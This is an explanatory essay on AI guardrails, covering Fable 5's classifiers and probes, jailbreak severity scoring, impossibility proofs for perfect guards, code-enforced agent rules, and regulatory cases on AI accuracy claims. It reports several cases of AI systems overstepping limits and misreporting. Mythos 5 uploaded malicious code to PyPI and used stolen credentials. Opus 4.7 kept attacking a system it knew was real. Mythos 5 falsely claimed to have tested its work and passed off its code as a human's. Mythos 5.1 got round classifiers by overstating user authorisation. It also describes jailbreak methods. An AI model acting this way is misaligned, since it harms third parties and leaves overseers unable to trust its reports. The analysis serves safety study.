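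Row A shows the margin for an ordinary model, and row B the much wider margin for Fable 5. The other three rows show increasingly serious jailbreaks. In row C, somebody gets past the boundary but only into the margin, where Anthropic puts the cases reported so far. Row D shows a narrow jailbreak that reaches one harmful behaviour, and row E shows a universal jailbreak.

A fence set well back from a cliff is a more accurate image than the road, because Fable 5's boundary affects many people who were never near the edge. Such a fence keeps walkers off a good deal of safe grass, and a walker who climbs it has broken a rule but is not yet in danger.

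Still, Anthropic's own list of uses shows a weakness in the diagram, which gives every request a single place on the line. For high-risk work, Anthropic explains that context, meaning who is asking and with what authorisation, separates legitimate uses from harmful ones. A security consultant and a burglar could type the same sentence, so, as with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing emails, no position of the boundary would allow one and block the other.

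Anthropic moved the boundary in August. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company admitted that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In its tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Flagged requests now go to a newer model, Opus 5. They still include virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional biologists still can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

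Anthropic illustrated the update with a diagram that moved the boundary towards the harmful end. That change alone would let through more dangerous requests as well as more harmless ones. The company says it checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, so the more important change was that the classifier got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which a line on a diagram can't show. Anthropic published no miss rate from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification and how much from a more permissive setting.

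### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic also blamed the June dispute on the lack of any agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it proposed four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives an attacker abilities well beyond those of existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different attacks |
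| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | An attacker can easily find the technique, for example because it is already online |

The fuller draft that Anthropic published after the relaunch combines the scores into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the risk, but they can't lower it.

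Capability gain counts for more than the other three. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same exploit code as in the Amazon report, so on that account the finding would score at or near zero. Anthropic drew up the scale just after losing access to its own product over that finding, which is a reason to seek outside views on the weighting.

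The draft illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak, with identical output from the model, would rate CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw.

This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it has an awkward consequence as a measure of safety. If several companies release powerful models with weak safeguards, the abilities of those models become part of the baseline. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that reaches the same abilities would then get a lower severity score than before, even though more people could carry out an attack.

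### Which layer "the safeguards" are

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had coaxed the model into carrying on after it had refused, a familiar weakness of nearly all language models. Anthropic said its strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model and stay on even when someone overcomes a refusal. It added that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information anybody could find.

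The reply is a good defence of outer layers, because a second protection was still there when refusal training failed. But customers also learn from it that the model's own refusals, which are the main protection for many subjects, can fail under persistent prompting. None of the classifiers in the launch post covers psychological manipulation, for instance. A school that bought Fable 5 because of its "strict guardrails" would probably expect them to apply to whatever a pupil might ask, but the strict ones apply only to a short list of subjects.

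Anthropic's tests show the difference. For the first two rows below, Anthropic tested requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with Fable 5's classifiers on and no system prompt.

| Test in the system card | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmless response | 97.1% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| Harmless but sensitive requests refused | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.35% |
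| Working exploits in the Firefox test | 88.4% | not reported | 8.8% |

On the harmful requests, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform the same to within the margin of error, so the classifiers add almost nothing there and the safety comes from training. On hacking, Anthropic didn't report results for Fable 5 because the classifiers fire so consistently that its performance is nearly that of Opus 4.8. In a separate test of attacks on the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Even where they work, then, they often flag a task only partway through, presumably because the first steps of an attack look like ordinary programming.

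Fable 5, the product described as "made safe for general use", consists of Mythos 5, a set of classifiers and an older model that takes over when a classifier is triggered. Anthropic also says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have similar alignment (how far a model's own behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the underlying model is the same. Both statements can be true, but a buyer who hears only the first may conclude that Anthropic made a safer model.

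The difference would matter most if somebody stole the model, because a thief who copied the parameters would get Mythos 5 without any classifiers. In the system card, Anthropic concedes that a highly capable state would have a significant chance of getting the unguarded model's biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the parameters. Anthropic doesn't think any state is now making this a priority.

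### A guard that reads the model's activity

Anthropic simplifies when it says its classifiers are separate from the model. The first of the two stages in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard takes its readings inside the model.

As a language model processes text, it computes a great many intermediate numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. Anthropic trains a probe, a very small classifier, to recognise the patterns in these numbers that accompany harmful exchanges. In the linear form that Anthropic described for an earlier version, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

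score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe screens all traffic. If its score is high enough, a second language model reads the conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

The probe needs almost no extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Anthropic's first system of classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, while the version with probes adds about 1%. Anthropic also considers a probe harder to fool, since an attacker can disguise a model's answer more easily than its internal activity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the method, reports that probes and external classifiers pick up partly different signals, so the two together resist attacks better than either alone. This is more encouraging about the risk of common-mode failure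 than Yang's result for pairs of language-model judges.

The order of the stages limits the benefit, however. The second classifier sees only what the probe passes on, so a harmful exchange that the probe misses never reaches it:

share of harmful exchanges blocked = share the probe flags × share of those the second stage blocks

If the probe flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage blocks 95% of what it receives, the system blocks about 93%, which is less than either figure. The arrangement is much better at avoiding false positives. If the probe flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second stage wrongly blocks 1% of those, only 0.05% of harmless exchanges are blocked. Anthropic can therefore set the probe to flag exchanges very readily, and it needs to, because the second stage never receives what the probe misses.

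A probe is hard to classify as either part of the model or a guardrail around it. It sits inside the model's computation but, unlike the steering vectors that Anthropic withdrew, doesn't change it. A customer also can't move a probe to another model, because its weights match one model's activations. For the public bug bounty on Opus 4.8, Anthropic could reuse the external classifier but had to train a new probe.

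### Misuse by users and conduct of the model

All of these classifiers deal with people who ask for something harmful. They protect less against what a model does on its own initiative during a task, and Anthropic found an example of such behavior in July.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems at three organisations during hacking exercises. In these tests, a model breaks into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

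Mythos 5 was responsible for one of these incidents. It wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, a public registry where programmers download code. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it obtained there to get further into the company's systems. Early on, the model had written in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then wrongly concluded that the internet it had reached was part of the simulation. An older model, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped.

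In these tests the models had their safety training but ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring, and the training alone didn't prevent the break-ins. Anthropic sees the episode mainly as a failure of its test arrangements, although it also judged that Mythos 5's conduct fell "short of ideal behavior". It says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. This is believable, because the testers had asked for hacking, which the classifiers screen for.

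Classifiers have no such cue for other misconduct. In the system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 claimed to have tested some work from end to end when it hadn't, and tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Like Llama Guard, Fable 5's classifiers aren't built to catch a model's false reports about its own work.

A model can also get round a safeguard itself, which the guardrail metaphor doesn't account for, because a car doesn't look for gaps in a barrier. While monitoring its own use of a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together with some even rarer cases of disabled checks, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

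### Safeguards as product tiers

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Customers need Anthropic's approval to have fewer safeguards. The company also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones left on. Anthropic can offer all of these versions from one set of parameters, so in this case it is largely accurate to describe safety as something separate that a company can add or remove.

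Tiers also answer part of the objection about context, because a company that has checked who its customers are can tell the security consultant from the burglar. The company then relies on that check, instead of the classifier, to prevent misuse. If a criminal takes over an approved customer's account, the safeguards Anthropic lifted for the customer are lifted for the criminal too, and only monitoring is likely to reveal the takeover.

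Anthropic kept the arrangement for its next release. According to TechSpot, Fable 5.1 is on general sale and blocks some high-risk work, while Mythos 5.1, built on the same model, has fewer restrictions and goes only to approved cybersecurity and life-science organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted in June that OpenAI already reserved unrestricted access to its strongest hacking-capable models for vetted researchers and for government and corporate partners. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would likewise give only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full cybersecurity abilities. A customer reading Astra's security test results therefore needs to know which version the testers used.

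## Two proofs that no guardrail can be perfect

Judging from experience with attackers, Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak. Two papers claim to prove something similar mathematically. One applies a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to prompts and concludes that for any fixed set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it. The other works out which rules a guard could enforce without mistakes. The first paper makes the larger claim, but its proof is weaker.

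### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

In May 2026, the peer-reviewed magazine IEEE Security & Privacy published a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards and measurement agency. When NIST announced the proof on 9 June, it said that some prompt will always make an AI system disregard its rules, and that attackers only have to find it.

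*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), the preprint of that article, builds on Gödel's 1931 discovery that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. It uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but a program that prints a million letters picked at random usually can't be much shorter than the letters themselves.

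Suppose a company's policy forbids certain prompts. There are infinitely many of them, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless padding. For a large number n, consider the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits". It is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt.

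For large n, a checker, meaning a program that verifies proofs, can never confirm the statement for a particular prompt, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts. Suppose it could. Then somebody could write a program that goes through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for one of the prompts, and then prints that prompt. This program consists of some fixed code and the number n. If the code takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, which takes 20 bits to write down, the program is 10,020 bits long. Yet it prints a prompt that, according to the accepted proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

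As set out in the preprint, the proof doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system. The checker fails to confirm a fact about the length of programs. Whether the policy forbids the prompt is never in doubt, because the argument considers only prompts that the policy blocks and needs a program that can go through them all.

Suppose a crude policy blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". Vassilev's theorem applies, since there are infinitely many such prompts and a checker can't establish how complex the most complex ones are. But one line of code blocks them all. An attacker can still ask about a bomb without using the word, but that is a flaw in the policy, which the theorem doesn't address.

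*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) restates the argument more formally and has the same gap. It shows that no proof system can prove both that a very complex output complies with the policy and that the output's complexity exceeds n. The difficulty lies entirely in proving the complexity, so the system may still be able to prove that the output complies, however complex it is.

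Vassilev's conclusion may well be true of the guardrails that companies use, but Gödel's theorem adds little support for it. The examples in his article are better evidence. He points out that "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history or academic cryptography, or a request for help with an attack. Attackers also hide requests in fiction, build up to them over a long conversation, or draw a key word in keyboard symbols. A fixed list of rules will very plausibly miss some of these requests because language is ambiguous.

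### Rules a program can check, and rules it can't

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, by Ahmed Amer, Loren Kinczel and Darrell Long, directly addresses whether a guard can recognise what a policy forbids. The answer depends on whether the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program, given any text, always finishes and correctly determines whether the text breaks the policy, however long that takes.

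The bank's rule against text in the format of a card number is decidable. A program can check the text by reading from left to right and counting digits, ignoring spaces and hyphens and resetting the count at any other character. The text breaks the rule if the count reaches sixteen and complies if the program reaches the end first. The rule doesn't cover a card number spelled out in words, so a bank can enforce it perfectly and still leak card numbers.

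Now suppose the chatbot also writes small programs for the bank's staff, and the bank forbids any program that would ever delete customer records. Running a program in a safe test environment can show that it breaks this rule, but can't always show that it complies. A program that hasn't deleted anything after an hour might still do so later.

Reading the program's text doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a perfect checker could read any program and correctly predict whether it will ever delete the records. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, deletes the records if the checker predicts it won't, and otherwise stops without deleting anything. The prediction is wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

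Amer and colleagues get the same result from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. For any program Q, one can write a second program that runs Q, without touching the records, and then deletes them. The second program deletes the records only if Q finishes, so anyone who could always predict the deletion could also always predict whether Q finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

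### The proof, step by step

Amer and colleagues assume that the model can produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices. They define a guard as any program that reads the prompt and the answer and always decides whether to block the answer or pass it. A guard is perfect if it blocks every forbidden answer and passes every permitted one. They prove that a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

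One half is easy, because if the policy is decidable, the guard can run the checking program on each answer and block any that break the policy.

For the other half, suppose that somebody has a perfect guard. The proof uses it to decide the policy:

1. Take any text and ask whether the policy forbids it.
2. Look for a prompt that could lead the model to produce this text, by trying every combination of prompt and random choices in turn. The search must succeed eventually, because the model can produce any text.
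3. Give the guard that prompt together with the text.
4. If the guard blocks the text, the policy forbids it. If the guard passes the text, the policy permits it.

These steps give the right answer for every text, so the policy is decidable. An undecidable policy, such as the rule about deleting records, therefore has no perfect guard.

Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it were wrong about only a thousand texts, a programmer could make it perfect by adding a list of a thousand corrections, but no guard for such a policy can be perfect. A guard that never misses a forbidden answer must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

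The same reasoning applies to truth. Even in ordinary arithmetic with addition and multiplication, no guard can block every false statement and pass every true one. (With addition alone, a program can decide which statements are true.)

It is less clear what can be proved about harm to people. Amer and colleagues prove that no guard can block exactly those messages that would lead a recipient to act harmfully, but their proof assumes a recipient who carries out any encoded program without error and without limits of time or memory. No bank customer can do this, and Amer and colleagues say the result "is not a theorem about persuasion". The theorem also can't be applied to a policy against misleading answers until someone defines exactly which answers count as misleading, and that definition may be decidable or undecidable.

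### Limited answers and statistical guards

The theorem doesn't apply to real chatbots, because they stop writing at some maximum length and so can't produce every finite text. That limit leaves only finitely many possible answers. A table could in principle list each one with the right verdict next to it, and that table would be a perfect guard.

That table exists in principle, but nobody could compile it. If a model picks from 100,000 words and word fragments and writes 1,000 of them, it has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single method can produce the right table for every maximum length. Their theorem doesn't rule out a usable guard for one particular product, or even show that one would be expensive.

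Other work suggests that the amount of computation required can be a barrier by itself. Ball, Gluch and colleagues study the computational difficulty of filtering harmful prompts. Amer and colleagues summarise that work as showing that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, an efficient filter may not exist even where a perfect one does. In 2024 Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already described censorship by meaning as undecidable. They also pointed out that a model can encode its answer so that only the recipient can read it, which defeats a guard even when answers are short.

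Vassilev offers a second theorem for systems that limit the length of a prompt, but its argument fails for large guards. A program can print any prompt by containing a copy of it, so no prompt is much more complex than its own length. A prompt of a million tokens (words or word fragments) is about 32 million bits long. The contradiction requires n to be larger than the program that contains the checker. If the checker is Llama Guard 4, its 12 billion parameters take up about 192 billion bits at 16 bits each, so no prompt within a million-token limit is complex enough. The statement about program length is then false for every allowed prompt, and the argument doesn't produce an unprovable truth.

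He also says that his results cover neural networks, because they compute like any other program. Limits on programs do apply to neural networks, but Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove, and a classifier doesn't prove anything. It compares a score with a threshold, so it can correctly block a request without a proof and can block a doubtful one to be safe. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which has impossibility results of its own, presents Gödel's theorem only as "a historical analogy".

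The decidability proof carries over much better, because its definition of a guard includes classifiers and language models. It also covers guards that make random choices. If the policy is undecidable, any such guard has at least one answer that it misjudges at least half the time.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) uses a different argument to prove a limit on wrappers that rewrite dangerous prompts instead of blocking them. It treats prompts as points in a continuous space. Suppose a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. In a series of safe prompts that get closer and closer to the boundary with unsafe ones, the wrapper changes none, so it can't suddenly change the prompt on the boundary either. That prompt reaches the model unchanged. The argument doesn't apply to most products sold as guardrails, because they are classifiers that block prompts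 outright, which is the kind of sudden jump it excludes.

### "Not perfect" and "not working"

Neither Vassilev nor Amer and colleagues give a figure for how often guardrails fail. A guardrail can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a tiny error rate, because almost all of those mistakes may be on texts that no customer will ever see.

Amer and colleagues show that a nearly perfect guard can exist even for an undecidable policy. Suppose that 999,999 out of every million answers a chatbot gives come from some finite list. A guard that passes the permitted answers on that list and blocks everything else would never miss a forbidden answer, and it would block a permitted one less than once in a million answers. But no general method can build such a guard for every list, so buyers still have to rely on measured error rates, with the difficulties that Amazon's percentages illustrate.

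Antivirus software is a useful precedent. In 1987 the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus. Companies kept selling virus scanners and people sensibly kept using them, because a scanner that catches most viruses is worth having.

A low average error rate doesn't protect against somebody who looks for the exceptions, however. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit:

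expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden answer through, and λ is the smallest loss this causes. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, one attack in 100 succeeds, and each success costs the bank at least $50,000, the bank loses on average at least 5 cents per conversation, or $50,000 per million conversations. This minimum holds however rarely the guard makes mistakes with ordinary customers.

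### Making attacks too expensive

Vassilev thinks defenders can't block every attack. He told NIST that they should instead aim for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends that red teams constantly look for new jailbreaks, and that companies update their guardrails against whatever the red teams find and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

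For an attacker who wants money, the idea comes down to a short calculation:

profit = (gain per use × number of uses before the fix) − cost of finding the jailbreak

Suppose an expert needs 40 hours at $100 an hour to find a jailbreak that allows a $1,000 fraud. The attacker would lose $3,000 by using it once but make a profit of $6,000 by using it ten times. Red teams raise the cost of finding a jailbreak by removing the easy ones, quick updates reduce the number of times anyone can use it, and payment limits reduce the gain from each use.

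The plan has weak points. Vassilev himself notes that when someone finds a flaw in one company's system, others soon exploit it in systems that share it. People who attack for political reasons don't need a profit, and few companies can outspend a hostile state. Defence is also a permanent expense, which Vassilev calls "the cost of even partial security".

This is good advice, but it follows from the fact that people keep finding new jailbreaks and doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

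### Waiting for the action

The bank can still enforce its rule against programs that would ever delete customer records by letting each program run and stopping it when it tries to delete one. Amer and colleagues prove that this kind of control, which they call a monitor, can be perfect, meaning that it stops every forbidden action and never stops a program that follows the rule. For this to work, the bank has to list the forbidden actions precisely, and the monitor has to see every action and be able to stop it.

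The method doesn't help when the harm is in the text itself. If the forbidden action is "showing the customer a false statement", the monitor has to determine whether the statement is false before the customer sees it, which is the original problem.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, an April 2026 study by Yining Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to find out how many of a company's rules for AI agents concern actions that fixed code can check. It reviewed 80 published tests of agents' safety and security. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe".

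Hong and colleagues then examined the rules for an agent that books flights, one that controls functions in a car and one that handles medical records. They judged that fixed code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74%. A simple check was enough for 88 of those. Before the airline's software cancels a ticket, for example, it can check that the ticket belongs to the customer and that the flight hasn't already left.

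The remaining rules mostly concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. One told the airline's agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Code can't reliably judge what counts as asking. The airline could use a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would then get none.

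The researchers also ran the agents with and without fixed code. In both cases the agents had the full rules in their instructions.

| Agent and model | Rules that code could enforce | Tasks with a violation, without code | Tasks completed, without code | Tasks completed, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20%, with another 10% unclear | 68% | 70% |
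| Car, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The code rejects every action that breaks a rule it covers, so violations of those rules necessarily fell to zero. The agents also completed more tasks in every test, although the gains for the airline were too small to rule out chance. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can try something else, whereas an unblocked agent carries on and finishes the task wrongly.

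Three agents are a small sample, and a language model wrote most of the medical rules. The zero also depends on the code receiving correct facts. In the airline test, the agent supplied the customer's identity for the ownership check, so a customer who convinced the agent that he was somebody else could presumably still cancel that person's ticket. An airline should take the identity from the customer's login, which the conversation can't change.

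### Which promises survive

The table applies the results to promises that a vendor might make.

| Promise | Status |
|---|---|
| "We block every answer that breaks your policy and no others, whatever the policy" | Ruled out for a model that can produce any text, because some policies are undecidable |
| "We stop every false statement and pass every true one" | Ruled out for such a model, even in arithmetic |
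| "We recognise every program that would ever delete your records, with no false alarms" | Ruled out if the guard only reads the program |
| "We block every harmful answer" | Possible, but perhaps only by blocking a great many harmless ones |
| "No answer will contain sixteen digits in a row" | Possible, with a few lines of code |
| "The agent can't cancel another customer's ticket" | Possible, if code checks every cancellation against the login |
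| "We miss fewer than 2% of the attacks in this test" | Possible, and only a measurement can confirm it |

For real products with a maximum answer length, the first two promises aren't strictly impossible. But a vendor has no general method for keeping them, so a buyer has no reason to believe them.

The claim "We block every harmful answer" deserves more suspicion than its place in the table suggests. It means little without a false-positive rate, because a guard that blocks everything would satisfy it. Amer and colleagues add that false positives can also be dangerous. A security tool might block the unfamiliar idea that would have helped an engineer find a flaw.

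Neither paper contradicts Amazon's "up to 88%" and "up to 99%", which are claims about measured performance. Cerence AI's claim of "hallucination-free responses" is harder to judge because it depends on how the assistant produces its replies. A car assistant that only reads out replies its makers have checked could meet that claim. One that answers any question in its own words would need a guard that can distinguish true statements from false ones on every subject, which no vendor has.

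Amer and colleagues think that anyone who sets a rule about meaning or effects should specify a tolerated error rate and the assumed kind of use and kind of attacker. Crash-test ratings for highway barriers already work in much the same way.

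## How regulators have tested percentage claims about AI products

A vendor that promises only a specific blocking rate doesn't contradict the mathematical limits on guardrails, but American consumer law requires it to have measured that rate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the US, and the attorney general of Texas have both acted against companies that allegedly advertised AI products with claims they couldn't support. None of these companies sold guardrails for language models, but one sold a text classifier and another a physical security barrier, so their claims resemble those of guardrail vendors.

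### False, or merely unsupported

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The FTC has long considered an advert deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer on a point that matters to the decision to buy. A factual claim breaks this rule if it is false or misleading, or if the company had no adequate evidence when it made the claim.

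A company must have evidence for a percentage claim when it publishes it. If it guesses that its filter blocks 95% of attacks, it has broken the rule even if a later test confirms the figure. The FTC can ask for the company's tests rather than test the filter itself, and if there are none, it has most of what it needs to prove its case.

### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that highlights sentences likely to be AI-written. Unlimited use cost $49 a month. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised that the tool "can predict with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated", and sometimes rounded the figure to 98%. It said the tool could detect writing by ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, and that its training material included blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

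The model in Workado's tool came from an undergraduate thesis by two students in Norway, Sivesind and Winje, who had put it online for anyone to use. Workado had not tested it on the marketing text its customers submitted. The students trained it on abstracts of research articles, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* reports 98.2% accuracy on such abstracts, almost exactly what Workado claimed for text of every kind. The students had also trained one model on introductions to Wikipedia articles and another on a mixture of introductions and abstracts. The training of either was closer to what Workado described.

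The students also tested the academic model on other kinds of text and published the results, which the FTC used.

| Text in the developers' tests | All texts classified correctly | AI-written texts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| Non-academic text | 74.5% at best | 53.2% |

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it described 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content". Its head of consumer protection, Chris Mufarrige, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The law firm Crowell & Moring repeated both statements in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*. But the complaint defines accuracy as the share of all texts that the model classifies correctly, and the best result on that measure was 74.5%. The 53.2% figure is recall, the share of AI-written texts that the model classifies correctly.

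If the two figures come from one test in which half the texts were AI-written, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human-written texts, whereas a coin toss would wrongly flag half of them. The coin comparison is fair only for a customer who submits nothing but AI-written text, which is the situation the complaint describes. The FTC's press release on the action therefore mislabeled a percentage.

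Workado's claim fails on either figure. In the table, the model passed about 97% of the human-written research abstracts, so if the 96% figure is right, almost all of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar text came from missing AI-written text. A customer would have seen few false alarms, and so would have had little reason to suspect a problem. A guard model that has learned to recognise one style of attack could also fail unnoticed when attackers change their style.

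Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0. Under the *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025, Workado can make claims about how well its AI detectors work only if they aren't misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them at the time. That means tests or other expert evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. The company must also keep its test records, email its subscribers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The order lasts 20 years and includes no fine or refund, but violating a final FTC order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

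Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's tool. The FTC declined because it considered the order's requirement that Workado have evidence for its claims sufficient. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) also described a requirement that Workado post a statement about its supporting evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order mentions that provision in its definitions but doesn't contain it, so Workado doesn't have to publish its evidence.

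### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, uses generative AI to summarize hospital patients' conditions and treatment in draft form. A mistake in a summary could affect a patient's care, so hospitals want to know how often the software hallucinates, or presents something false as fact. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same rate written differently.

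Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated Pieces under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. In September 2024 he called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals, but he gave no error rate of his own. There is therefore much less public evidence against Pieces than against Workado, whose figure anyone could compare with the students' results.

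However, a rate this low is very hard to establish. If the rate means severe errors per summary, and reviewers check n summaries without finding one, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries against patients' records and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to check, but a hospital could reasonably ask how many anyone had checked.

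The rate also depends on what counts as severe. If a summary gives the wrong dose of a drug and a nurse notices in time, reviewers who grade the possible harm would call the error severe, but those who grade the actual harm might not.

Pieces denies wrongdoing and maintains that it reported its rate accurately. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said the press release misrepresented the agreement. It said the agreement concerns only how it reported hallucination rates and doesn't mention the safety of its products, and that there was no evidence of any risk to the public. It also pointed out that the industry has no common system for grading hallucinations in hospital summaries, so it had spent several years developing one. The lack of a common system is a fair defence against the charge of ignoring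 a standard, but it is also a good reason to explain the grading to hospitals, since they can't look it up elsewhere.

The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise that a company files with a district court for approval under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* section. Pieces promised to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to explain more clearly how it describes their performance. It must also tell customers and hospital staff how the products could cause harm and how to use them. Pieces paid no penalty, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The agreement expires after five years, but the attorney general can end it after one if Pieces asks.

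Texas focused more on what Pieces tells its customers, while the FTC focused more on the evidence Workado keeps, and someone buying a guardrail would want both.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums, and advertises their AI as an advantage over ordinary metal detectors. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had misrepresented the scanners by claiming that they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70%.

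In October 2022, one of Evolv's scanners reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. That presumably means about half of the people walking through set off the scanner without carrying a weapon. If it meant that half of the alarms were false, the other half would have been real weapons, which is unlikely at a school. The officials had to choose between missing more weapons and raising more false alarms, a tradeoff a bank also faces when it sets a filter's threshold. Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors* reports that the FTC objected to Evolv's suggestion that customers could avoid this tradeoff.

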